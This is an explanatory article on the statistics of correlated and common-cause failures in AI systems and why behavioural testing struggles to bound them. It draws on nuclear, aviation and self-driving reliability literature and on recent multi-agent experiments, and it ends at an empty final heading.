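# Can behavioural testing rule out correlated failures in deployed AI systems?

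## What a correlated failure is and what a behavioural test observes

A correlated failure occurs when two or more systems fail on the same occasion more often than they would if their failures were independent. Healthcare, finance and education already rely on a small number of general-purpose AI models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a fault in one of them can reach every application that depends on it. Developers look for such faults largely with behavioural tests, which judge a system only by its outputs or actions on chosen inputs. These tests include functional tests, benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

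A hypothetical fleet has 10,000 copies of one model, each of which fails on one day in 10,000. If the copies fail independently, one fails per day on average, and eight or more fail on the same day only about once in 270 years. If every failure instead comes from a single cause that affects all the copies at once, the whole fleet fails on one day in 10,000, or roughly once in 27 years, and no copy fails on any other day. The long-run average is one failure a day in both cases. Testing a single copy can't distinguish them, because it passes on 99.99% of days either way, and a tester who runs it for 1,000 days has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

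Testing all 10,000 copies side by side does better, but the result can mislead. The independent fleet produces at least one failure on about 63% of days, so a month's trial would almost certainly find some. The fleet with the shared cause would very probably have no failures in that month and so look like the more reliable of the two. Only a tester who already knew how often one copy fails could tell this result apart from excellent reliability and treat it as a warning.

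### Correlated, common-cause and cascading failures

Failures are correlated if they coincide more often than they would by chance, whatever the reason. Two narrower terms specify how this happens. In a common-cause failure, one shared cause makes several systems fail. In a cascading failure, one system's failure causes another's. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the international standard for safety electronics in cars, distinguishes the two by whether the failures result directly from one event or root cause, as in a common-cause failure, or pass from one failed component to the next, as in a cascade.

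Suppose several medical assistants, made by different companies, learned the maximum dose of a drug from the same web page, and the page was wrong. Each assistant gives the wrong dose to anyone who asks. No assistant influences any other, so this is a common-cause failure, and the cause is in the training data. If the same assistants all ran in one data centre and it lost power, they would all stop at once. That would also be a common-cause failure, but nothing would be wrong with any of the models, and no question put to them would have revealed their dependence on one power supply.

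*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a cascade in which a fictional manufacturer runs its supply chain with four AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools, with little supervision). The forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These three agents did their own work competently, but none of them questioned the number.

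The two failures would have been stopped in different ways. Cutting the messages between the supply-chain agents would have confined the error to the forecast. The medical assistants exchange no messages, so someone would have had to correct the fact or bring in an assistant that learned it from a different source. Real cases can involve both kinds of failure. ISO notes that a cascade can be the root cause of a common-cause failure. And if the purchasing agent runs on the same model as the forecasting agent, it may well misread the same chart when it goes back to check.

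Definitions of common-cause failure differ. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a 1995 technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that no standard definition exists, despite the nuclear industry's efforts to prevent such failures. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its reviewers of reactor control systems, uses the term only for failures caused by latent design defects, which are faults already in a system that have no effect until some condition triggers them. A power supply that breaks at random would fall under separate guidance. The wider definition, which covers any shared cause, suits deployed AI better because a wiring fault can leave the hospital without any of its assistants, just as a fault in the model's weights can.

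How components fail can matter as much as when they fail. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and goes into a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift the same way, the difference stays small and the comparison detects nothing. A company that puts one question to several models and accepts the majority answer relies on a similar comparison. It can notice a problem when the models give different wrong answers, but when they give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation. Reid and colleagues imagine a fraud-detection system of five agents, all variants of one base model, that meets a fraud scheme the base model consistently misclassifies. All five miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

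### Failing together without a defect in common

Systems can also fail together when they are linked only by the inputs they receive. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) explain in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* ("monoculture" usually means many users depending on the same or similar models) that if two AI models succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more often than their accuracies alone would predict, even without any meaningful dependence between them. When they added the difficulty of each question to their statistical baseline, much of the apparent excess agreement in two large sets of multiple-choice results disappeared, and some correlations moved from strongly positive to slightly negative. Zinner (2026) reports a similar drop in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a self-published study that has not been peer reviewed. The median agreement between models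 was 0.498, on a scale where zero is chance agreement. After Zinner adjusted for difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018.

These results bear on why models fail together, but they don't change how often it happens. An operator who relies on two models to catch each other's mistakes is no better protected by knowing that both failed because the question was hard. The cause does affect the remedy, since switching to another supplier may remove a factual error that both models share but will do little if the page they are reading is illegible.

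Analysts also cannot always tell a hard question from a shared blind spot, because they have to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. When Jo and colleagues ran their procedure on OpenAI's models alone, the correlations among them were indistinguishable from noise, because a question that all of those models missed counted as hard. The correlations appeared as the researchers added other developers' models for comparison.

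### What the test record contains

A behavioural test records the inputs, what the system did with each one, and whether it passed. The pass rate is the share of test items on which the system succeeds. The test does not record the training data, the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds), the chips and power feed the system runs on, or the supplier whose next update will reach every customer. The pass rate also omits which items the system failed, so two models with the same pass rate may have failed on the same questions or on entirely different ones.

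The record also has nothing on inputs that nobody tried, where latent defects can survive. According to *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report on reactor control computers, a common-cause failure requires a fault present in several components and an event that triggers it. The failures must also come too close together for anyone to repair one before the next. A test exposes the fault only if it supplies the trigger. For software, the trigger can be a particular sequence of signals, and the IAEA lists tests that missed the revealing sequence among the ordinary reasons why software goes wrong in service.

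Testing one agent by itself misses cascades for another reason, which is that no error can pass between agents during the test. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In their supply-chain example, a tester who gave the purchasing agent a correct forecast would have found nothing wrong with the agent.

### Copies of one model

Identical copies are the extreme case of a shared cause because they have the same weights and therefore the same latent defects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, summarises an earlier analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a model's errors become perfectly correlated across the institutions that use it. This is exactly true of a classifier that always returns the same answer to the same input. If one copy gets a loan application wrong, every copy given that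 application does too. The joint failure rate (the probability that all the copies fail on the same input) therefore equals the failure rate of one copy, so adding copies gives no extra protection.

Language models usually pick their words by random sampling, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Reid and colleagues add that small changes in wording can sharply alter an agent's performance, and that agents may lose track of earlier instructions as a conversation grows. Copies may also use different tools, with one searching the web and another consulting a company database. Sampling makes copies less likely to share occasional errors, but it does little about systematic ones. If a model gets a question wrong 30% of the time, ten copies that sample separately will seldom all fail, and a vote among them will usually be right. If it gets the question wrong 99.9% of the time,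 the ten copies will nearly always be wrong together.

How often copies with a shared defect fail together depends on what triggers it. Suppose that all 10,000 copies in the fleet have the same defect and that a certain rare phrase sets it off. If the phrase turns up at random in customers' requests, about one copy fails on an average day, and to the operator the fleet looks like the independent one. If the trigger is instead a calendar date, or a change in a tool that every copy calls, the whole fleet fails at once. An operator who sees only scattered single failures therefore can't conclude that the copies have no defect in common.

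Buying from several suppliers moves a system away from this limiting case, but by less than the number of suppliers suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance, and warns that the number of providers may overstate a system's real diversity.

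### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that testing has ruled out correlated failures could mean any of the following:

1. No shared cause exists. Nothing in the systems' data, weights, software, hardware or supply could make several of them fail.
2. The failures are independent. The joint failure rate equals the product of the separate failure rates.
3. The joint failure rate is below a stated bound, under stated conditions.

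Behavioural testing cannot establish that the AI systems companies now deploy have no shared cause of failure. For copies of one model, that claim is false from the start. For systems that differ, a test would have to supply every possible trigger. The NRC accepts testing alone as a way to rule out a common-cause failure from latent design defects, but only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every executable path through the logic and every transition between modes of operation. The tested system must also accurately represent the one to be installed. A simple enough device can meet that standard, but a language model has too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of possible prompts of just 1,000 tokens is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros, and even trying them all would not test the power supply.

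A test can disprove independence. The tester runs the systems on the same items and compares the rate of joint failures with the product of the separate failure rates. Proving independence is harder, because a finite sample can only show that any departure from it is probably small on inputs like those in the test. Jo and colleagues also prove that, for any pattern of joint failures, some sufficiently rich set of hidden factors will make the models look independent once the analyst has allowed for them. Anyone who claims independence therefore needs to state what they have allowed for, and which models and inputs the claim covers. An operator who wants to know how often all the systems fail at once needs to measure independence without allowing for the difficulty of the items. Independence is also not the same as the absence of a shared cause, since systems can share a defect and still fail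 almost independently, like the fleet with the rare phrase, or fail together without sharing one, like the two typists.

The bounded claim is weaker but usually more useful. A company might say that, on requests like last quarter's, its assistant and the monitor that checks it both fail on the same request less than once in 100,000 requests. This can be true even when the systems' failures share causes and are clearly dependent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach to people who apply to several banks or employers, focusing on the probability that all the models fail the same applicant rather than on each model's error rate. Trying another bank does not help an applicant if every bank's model makes the same mistake. Behavioural tests can support a bounded claim if they run the systems together, draw inputs from the operational profile (the distribution of inputs and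 conditions that the systems meet in use), and include enough trials for the bound in question. They support the claim only under the stated conditions. For example, if nobody interrupted the power during the test or set the clock forward to a date that triggers a defect, the bound does not cover either event.

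## What separate pass rates say about failing together

Benchmark tables usually give a separate pass rate for each system, which limits the joint failure rate only loosely.

### The bounds for two systems

Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of two systems (one minus the pass rate), and let p₁₂ be their joint failure rate. Then

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ p₁₂ ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The upper limit holds because every joint failure is also a failure of each system, so joint failures can't outnumber the failures of the more reliable one. The lower limit rises above zero only when the systems fail so often that their failures have to overlap. If each fails on 60% of a test, they must fail together on at least 20% of it. Systems good enough to deploy rarely fail that often, so their lower limit is usually zero.

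*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) draws two events as circles whose areas equal their probabilities, 0.29 and 0.22 in its example. The overlap can be anything from zero, when the circles lie apart, to 0.22, when the smaller circle lies inside the larger. Independence is the single case in which the overlap equals the product, 0.0638. The two areas alone can't give a tighter range, because sliding one circle across the other changes the overlap but not the areas. Similarly, moving a model's failure from one test item to another can change how often it fails together with another model, but leaves its pass rate unchanged.

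If models A and B each pass 990 of the same 1,000 items, they could share anywhere from zero to ten failures. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1.

| No failures shared | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 980 | 10 |
| A fails | 10 | 0 |

| Independence (average over many tests) | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
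| A passes | 980.1 | 9.9 |
| A fails | 9.9 | 0.1 |

| All failures shared | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 990 | 0 |
| A fails | 0 | 10 |

Both models score 99.0% in every table, but B's usefulness as a backup for A depends on how many failures they share. B correctly handles all ten requests that A gets wrong if they share no failures, and none of them if they share all ten. A company that multiplies the two failure rates expects both models to fail on one request in 10,000, but the true figure could be one in 100.

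### Measuring the overlap

Two common measures compare the joint failures with what independence predicts. The simpler one is the ratio p₁₂ / (p₁p₂), which equals 1 under independence. The other is the correlation coefficient phi, written φ, which is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Phi (φ) is 0 when the two systems fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. In the example, if the systems share all ten failures, φ is 1 and the ratio is 100; if they share only one, φ is 0.09 and the ratio is 10.

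Even a small correlation, such as a φ of 0.1, can make joint failures much more common than independence predicts, and the effect grows as the systems become more reliable. When both systems have the same failure rate p, the ratio of actual to predicted joint failures is 1 + φ(1 − p)/p. At a φ of 0.1, joint failures are almost twice as common as predicted when p is 10%, about 11 times as common when p is 1%, and about 100 times as common when p is 0.1%.

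Phi can also rank pairs of systems wrongly when their failure rates differ. Suppose model A fails on 1% of items, and model C fails on 10%, including every item that A fails. Their φ is only 0.30, the highest value possible with those two failure rates, because C's many other failures lower it. Model D also fails on 1% of items and shares half of its failures with A, which gives a φ of 0.49. Someone who chose A's backup by the lower φ would pick C, even though D succeeds on half of the items that A fails and C succeeds on none of them. The ratio leads to the same mistake (10 for C and 50 for D), since it cannot exceed one divided by the larger failure rate.

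*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment in which this happened. One agent handed its work to another on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and fixed code scored both. The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b. The second ran on the same model, on a smaller model from the same developer (ministral-8b), or on another developer's model (gemma-3-12b-it). Each pairing ran 6,000 tasks. The ratios below follow from the published counts.

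| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | φ | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| ministral-8b | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 0.82 | 2.4 |

The pairing with ministral-8b looks the least correlated by φ, yet its two agents failed together most often. When the first agent failed, ministral-8b also failed 97% of the time, compared with 87% for gemma-3-12b-it. But ministral-8b also failed alone on 757 tasks, compared with gemma's 225, which lowered its φ. Bhardwaj and colleagues also compared the pairings by the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails by the odds that it fails when the first passes. Unequal failure rates don't limit how high the odds ratio can go, and the two mixed pairings'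 odds ratios differed by no more than sampling error. The researchers disclose that they chose to lead with the odds ratio after seeing the results. Two copies of one model were the most strongly associated pairing on every measure they tried.

Some of this overlap may be cascading failure, since a bad handoff makes the second agent's job harder. But same-model pairs also had the strongest association in two smaller sets of runs where the agents exchanged nothing. A harder problem is that ministral-8b is both a different model and a weaker one, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of sharing a model from that of competence.

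The table also shows why readers need the failure rates to interpret a ratio. With failure rates near 40%, a ratio of 2.5 is almost the highest possible, even though it is much lower than the 11 in the earlier example.

### Three or more systems, and majority votes

For m systems with failure rates p₁ to pₘ, the probability that all of them fail on the same item is at least max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) and at most the smallest of the failure rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for all systems passing, and show that each end of the range can be reached. If failures were independent, adding a third model with a 1% failure rate to A and B would cut the expected rate of joint failure from one in 10,000 items to one in a million. But the upper bound stays at one in 100 however many such models the company adds, so separate pass rates can't guarantee a lower rate of joint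 failure.

Even the overlap between every pair of models doesn't determine how many items they all fail. Suppose three models each fail ten of 1,000 items and every pair shares five failures. All three could fail the same five items, with each model failing five more on its own. Or each model could share five failures with one partner and a different five with the other, so that no item is failed by all three. Every pairwise table and every φ is identical in the two cases.

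Which case is better depends on how the company combines the answers. If a request succeeds whenever any one model gets it right, the company does better when the overlaps fall on different items, because no item is then failed by all three models. A majority vote fails whenever at least two models are wrong, so it does better when the overlaps coincide, failing on five items instead of 15. With three models that each fail 1% of the time, the vote's failure rate can be anywhere from zero to 1.5%, so the vote can be worse than using one of the models alone. If the failures were independent, the rate would be about 0.03%.

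Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed all 28 ways in which three classifiers could each get six of ten items right. Depending on the case, a majority vote among them was right on 40% to 90% of items, compared with 64.8% under independence. The vote beat the independent figure in 12 cases, matched the 60% of a single classifier in 11 and fell below 60% in five. The researchers found no clear relationship between the pairwise associations and the accuracy of the vote. They also point out that nobody knows which of the 28 cases is most likely in practice, so the counts can't be read as probabilities.

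The favourable end of the range requires models to fail on different items more often than chance would produce. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, consider such negative correlation very unlikely in real classification problems. An operator without joint data therefore has little reason to expect a better result than independence would give, and the pass rates alone don't rule out a much worse one.

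### Certifying a combination without assuming independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues aim to certify a system's combined reliability without assuming that its agents fail independently. They first show that assuming independence can make the estimate too low or too high, depending on the system's design. If two agents must both succeed, positive correlation makes the product of their pass rates too low, because their failures overlap more often and leave more tasks on which both succeed. If one agent backs up the other, positive correlation makes the product of their failure rates too low, which overstates how much the backup helps.

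Without the assumption, the bounds alone are often too weak to certify anything. Four agents that each pass 75% of tasks might never all pass the same task, since each could fail a different quarter of them.

Fitting a statistical model of the dependence can be even worse. In two artificial cases, three agents have identical separate and pairwise pass rates, but all three pass together 39.2% of the time in one case and 33.0% in the other. A standard dependence model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, fits the 39.2% case and cannot distinguish it from the 33.0% case using those rates. In simulations of the 33.0% case, the model's nominally 95% reliable lower limit was valid in 36% of trials with 250 tasks but only 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

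In their alternative, the tester runs all the agents on the same tasks and measures how often each agent passes, how often each pair passes together and, for a tighter result, how often each group of three does. The tester then puts a confidence interval around each rate. A linear program (a standard optimisation method) finds the lowest probability that every agent passes, across all joint patterns of passes and failures that fit the intervals. The researchers prove that this lower bound is valid at the chosen confidence level however the agents' failures depend on each other, and that no method could get a higher bound from exact values of the same rates. The proof assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of tasks, the model versions or the arrangement of agents changes.

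In a test with four copies of mistral-small-24b, all four passed together on 53.3% of 717 tasks. The separate and pairwise pass rates gave a certified floor of 24.6%, and adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

The amount of extra testing the method requires varies. The tester has to run every agent on the same tasks, because the method can't use results from separate test runs. It also splits its allowance for error among ten or fourteen rates, which widens each interval. The number of possible pass/fail patterns doubles with each added agent, from 16 for four agents to more than a quadrillion for fifty.

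When all the agents have run on the same tasks, a tester can also count how often they all passed. Bhardwaj and colleagues include this direct count as an option, and for the 717 tasks it would give a floor of about 50%. Their linear program is more useful when the tester has joint results for pairs or groups of three agents but has not run the whole combination.

A more basic limitation is that the certificate gives a floor on how often all four agents pass, while anyone relying on backups needs to know how often they all fail. A 41% floor would still allow all four to fail on up to 59% of tasks. The same method could produce a ceiling on joint failure by searching for the highest probability that every agent fails, but the paper reports no such figure. The paper declares a conflict of interest, as one of its authors is affiliated with the company that develops the certification software.

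### What a tester needs to publish

If a tester publishes the pass rates of two systems and one extra number, the count of items that both failed, readers can work out φ, the ratio and every cell of the table. For three systems, the tester must publish four extra numbers, one for each pair and one for all three together, and for ten systems, 1,013.

It is simpler to publish the item-level results, with a row for each item and a column for each system. Readers can then count joint failures for any group of systems and apply the voting rule they plan to use. They can also give more weight to items that resemble their own requests, or add a column for a system tested later.

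The systems' results can be compared only if all the systems ran on the same items under the same conditions, so the tester should record the model versions, prompts, settings, tools and times. If system A runs on Monday and system B on Tuesday, a network outage on Monday looks like a failure of A alone, even if it would have stopped both.

The record should include items that produced no usable answer. In a supplementary run by Bhardwaj and colleagues with a Meta model as the first agent, 1,365 of 2,000 planned tasks produced no usable response, nearly always because the model returned empty text. The remaining 635 contained a single joint failure. The researchers treat that result as descriptive only, because the model might well have failed the tasks where it returned nothing, and leaving them out could hide joint failures.

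Even a complete record can be too short to reveal a correlation. If two models each fail on 1% of items and the correlation between their failures (φ) is 0.1, a test of 1,000 items has about a one-in-three chance of recording no joint failures.

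## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

A test in which nothing fails still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, and the limit tightens as the test gets longer. If a system fails on a proportion p of inputs, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a flawless run would have only a 5% chance:

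(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 failure-free tests support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 inputs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same rule for self-driving cars. At 99.99% confidence the limit is about 9.2/n, so the same claim needs about three times as many tests. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

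The 95% measures how hard the test would have been for an unreliable system to pass, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It is not the probability that the system is good enough. If a company tests 100 systems that each fail on average once in 1,000 inputs, about five will pass 3,000 tests without a failure.

### What the rule assumes

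The rule holds only if the tests are independent of each other. If 3,000 tests are 300 questions, each trivially worded in ten ways, they may provide little more evidence than 300 tests, and the limit is then one failure in 100. Car cameras raise the same problem because they take 20 to 30 nearly identical pictures a second. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore count a picture as new only after the car has moved between one and ten metres.

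The tests must also come from the operational profile. If 5% of customers write in a language that the tests left out, the system could fail on all their requests and still pass. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers have no method for calculating a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

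The system must stay the same throughout the tests. A developer who fixes a failure on test 2,900 can't simply count the 2,899 earlier passes towards the repaired version, because the fix may have added a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can raise the failure rate. A supplier's update to a model restarts the count for the same reason.

Finally, someone has to notice every failure. If the marking catches a random half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, the test puts no limit on that kind. In their later article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. This makes doubts about the software that runs the tests, and about how answers are judged right or wrong, more important. When one language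 model marks another's answers, it will pass wrong answers that rest on a false belief both models hold.

### Two channels and one joint claim

Suppose a company uses an assistant and a monitor that checks it, and each passes all 3,000 of its tests. The company can then be 95% confident that each fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. It multiplies the two limits and claims that both fail together on fewer than 1 in a million.

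Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the channels fail independently, which the two results don't show. Without independence, the joint failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Running both channels on the same 3,000 inputs without a joint failure gives the same upper limit. If the true joint failure rate were one in 10,000, or 100 times the company's claim, the 3,000 tests would still have about a 74% chance of showing no joint failure.

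To support the claim directly, the company needs about 3 million joint tests in which the two channels never fail together, though either may fail alone. If a person took five minutes to judge each test, judging them all would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

Testing for correlation instead of joint failure does not reduce the number of tests the company needs. Gottschalk and colleagues work out how many it would take to show that the failures are nearly uncorrelated. If both channels have failure rate p, the formula for φ gives a joint failure rate of about φp + p², compared with p² under independence. The company can ignore the φp term only if φ is well below p, which is 0.001 here. But chance alone makes a correlation measured over n joint tests vary by about 1/√n, so even showing that φ is no greater than 0.001 takes roughly 3 million joint tests, assuming the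 true correlation is zero. The estimate is rough for failures this rare, because 3 million tests would include only about three joint failures under independence.

The company can't calculate φ from the 3,000 tests that both channels passed, because there are no failures to compare. If it knew that φ was no higher than 0.01, it would need to show that each channel fails less than about once in 10,000 inputs, which takes some 30,000 tests per channel. That is far fewer than 3 million, but the company would need evidence besides those tests to establish the limit on φ.

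### The argument that testing cannot establish extreme reliability

The same difficulty led Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, to conclude that testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of software on which lives depend (*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, 1991). Littlewood and Strigini separately reached much the same conclusion.

1. Some systems must almost never fail. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a critical system at that limit would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The official requirement excluded software faults, but they argue that software deserves no exemption where engineers put numbers on every other risk.

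2. Testing such a system directly takes too long. If it may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli put a test with acceptably small risks of a wrong verdict at 342 years.

3. Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the wait enough. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to find and improves the program less. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the journal version of their paper, Butler and Finelli extend the trend from an experiment in which repairs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. To reach the aviation target, programmers would have to remove 23 faults,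 and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

4. Redundancy produces the required number only if failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that vote once a second, each of which fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli estimate that its chance of failing in any one hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

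5. No feasible experiment can show independence at that level. The formula for the vote's failure rate contains the rate at which each pair of programs fails together, and that rate must be at least as low as the target for the whole system. Measuring it directly is therefore as hard as testing the whole system.

6. Other evidence helps but doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects. An assessor who started with no opinion of the method should still expect it to fail on the next project with a probability of one in 12. A mathematical proof can contain errors, and it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

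Butler and Finelli illustrate the fifth step with programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If coincident failures actually occurred once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing none. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would overestimate the reliability of a three-program system more than 300-fold.

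Experiments on less reliable programs, which fail often enough to study, have shown that programs don't always fail independently. But they can't show that highly reliable programs do, because that would require extrapolating from one kind of program to the other. A general formula for dependence would have the same problem. To check it, researchers would need many sets of highly reliable programs and, by Butler and Finelli's estimate, more than 100,000 years of testing for each.

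Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with a prior belief, doesn't remove the problem by itself. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of running for the same period again. This observer therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing to give the program an even chance of surviving another billion. In another of their examples, an observer who concludes after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must have more or less believed that from the start.

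Highly reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches in the United States that were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year. Engineers could establish this only by watching many copies in service. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. How much an assessor can claim depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

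The argument is therefore weaker for less demanding targets and for systems that are quick to test. Butler and Finelli make an exception for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can run an input every tenth of a second, because they could then test it to the aviation standard in about 16 days. An AI company that wants to limit joint failures to one in 100,000 requests needs about 300,000 joint tests, which is feasible if it can trust automated marking. A limit of one in a billion would require 3 billion tests.

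### Redundant perception in self-driving cars

Gottschalk and colleagues apply this arithmetic to the neural networks that detect other road users. On German roads in 2019, people drove at least 250 million kilometres for each fatal accident that a driver caused. The researchers want automated cars to be at least ten times safer than that, with perception faults causing only part of the remaining deaths. In the most favourable case, a direct test at 95% confidence would need 1.5 trillion labelled images, and the labelling alone would cost more than a trillion euros.

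Two independent networks, either of which could detect a road user by itself, would cut this to about 52 million images. With a correlation of only 0.01 between their failures, the number rises back to 37 billion. The researchers then trained networks on small standard image sets to see how low the correlation could get.

In the first experiments, pairs of networks classified handwritten letters or photographs of animals and vehicles. The two networks in a pair could share or differ in their training images, architecture and method of setting initial weights. Only the training images made much difference to φ. Using separate sets lowered it from 0.71 to 0.58 on the letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 on the photographs.

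Even this improvement is doubtful protection against joint failure, because the networks with separate training images were also less accurate. Going by the published averages, both networks failed together on about 6.5% of letters whether or not they shared training images. On the photographs, the joint failure rate rose from about 22% with shared images to about 26% with separate ones. As in the experiment with ministral-8b, φ fell because the networks made more errors that they did not share.

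Gottschalk and colleagues next trained pairs of networks to make different errors. Whenever one network got an image wrong, the training penalised the other for giving weight to the same wrong answer. A very strong penalty brought φ on the letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty lowered φ to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%.

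In groups of five networks with ordinary training, all five were wrong at once on about 4% of letters. If their errors had been independent, five networks with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on only a few letters in a million. Training the five to differ reduced the 4% to 3% at best.

Giving each network different information lowered the correlation further. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their average φ was 0.24 without any special training. All five still failed together on about 3% of digits, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected if their failures were independent. The experiments show that separate training, and even training aimed at independence, can leave most of the shared errors in place. They don't establish how correlated a real car's sensors would be, because these are small academic tasks and different views of a digit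 are less distinct than a camera and a radar.

### Adding justified prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge to reduce testing. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues object that few assessors can justify so much detail, and that the invented parts can determine the answer when a test contains few or no failures. In their method, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below some target. The result is the lowest confidence after the test that any prior distribution consistent with this statement would give.

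One of their theorems identifies the most pessimistic prior. Suppose that the assessor is 90% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 inputs, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000. If the test contains no failures, the most pessimistic prior puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate within the first limit. It puts the other 10% on a rate just above one in 1,000, which exceeds the second limit but is the hardest such rate to detect.

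The better of these systems passes n tests with probability 0.9999ⁿ, and the worse one with probability of about 0.999ⁿ. The assessor's confidence after n passes is therefore at least

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% confidence after about 830 tests, compared with 3,000 under the 3/n rule. Confidence here is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's prior belief, which is different from what confidence means under the 3/n rule.

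The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence instead of 90% needs about 3,300 tests, and one who starts with 95% needs none. The argument therefore depends on justifying the starting figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, were free of dangerous faults. They have most hope for simple safety devices, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can check them by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of a machine-learning system correct.

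The method also applies to joint failures. If the company with the assistant and the monitor could justify 90% confidence that they fail together no more than once in 10 million inputs, it would need about 830,000 joint tests, instead of 3 million, to claim a joint failure rate below one in a million. But the prior must then be about joint failures. An assessor who gets the 90% by multiplying the channels' separate failure rates has again assumed that the channels fail independently. Zhao and colleagues still expect some reliability targets to stay out of reach.

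### Failures of different kinds and correlated tests

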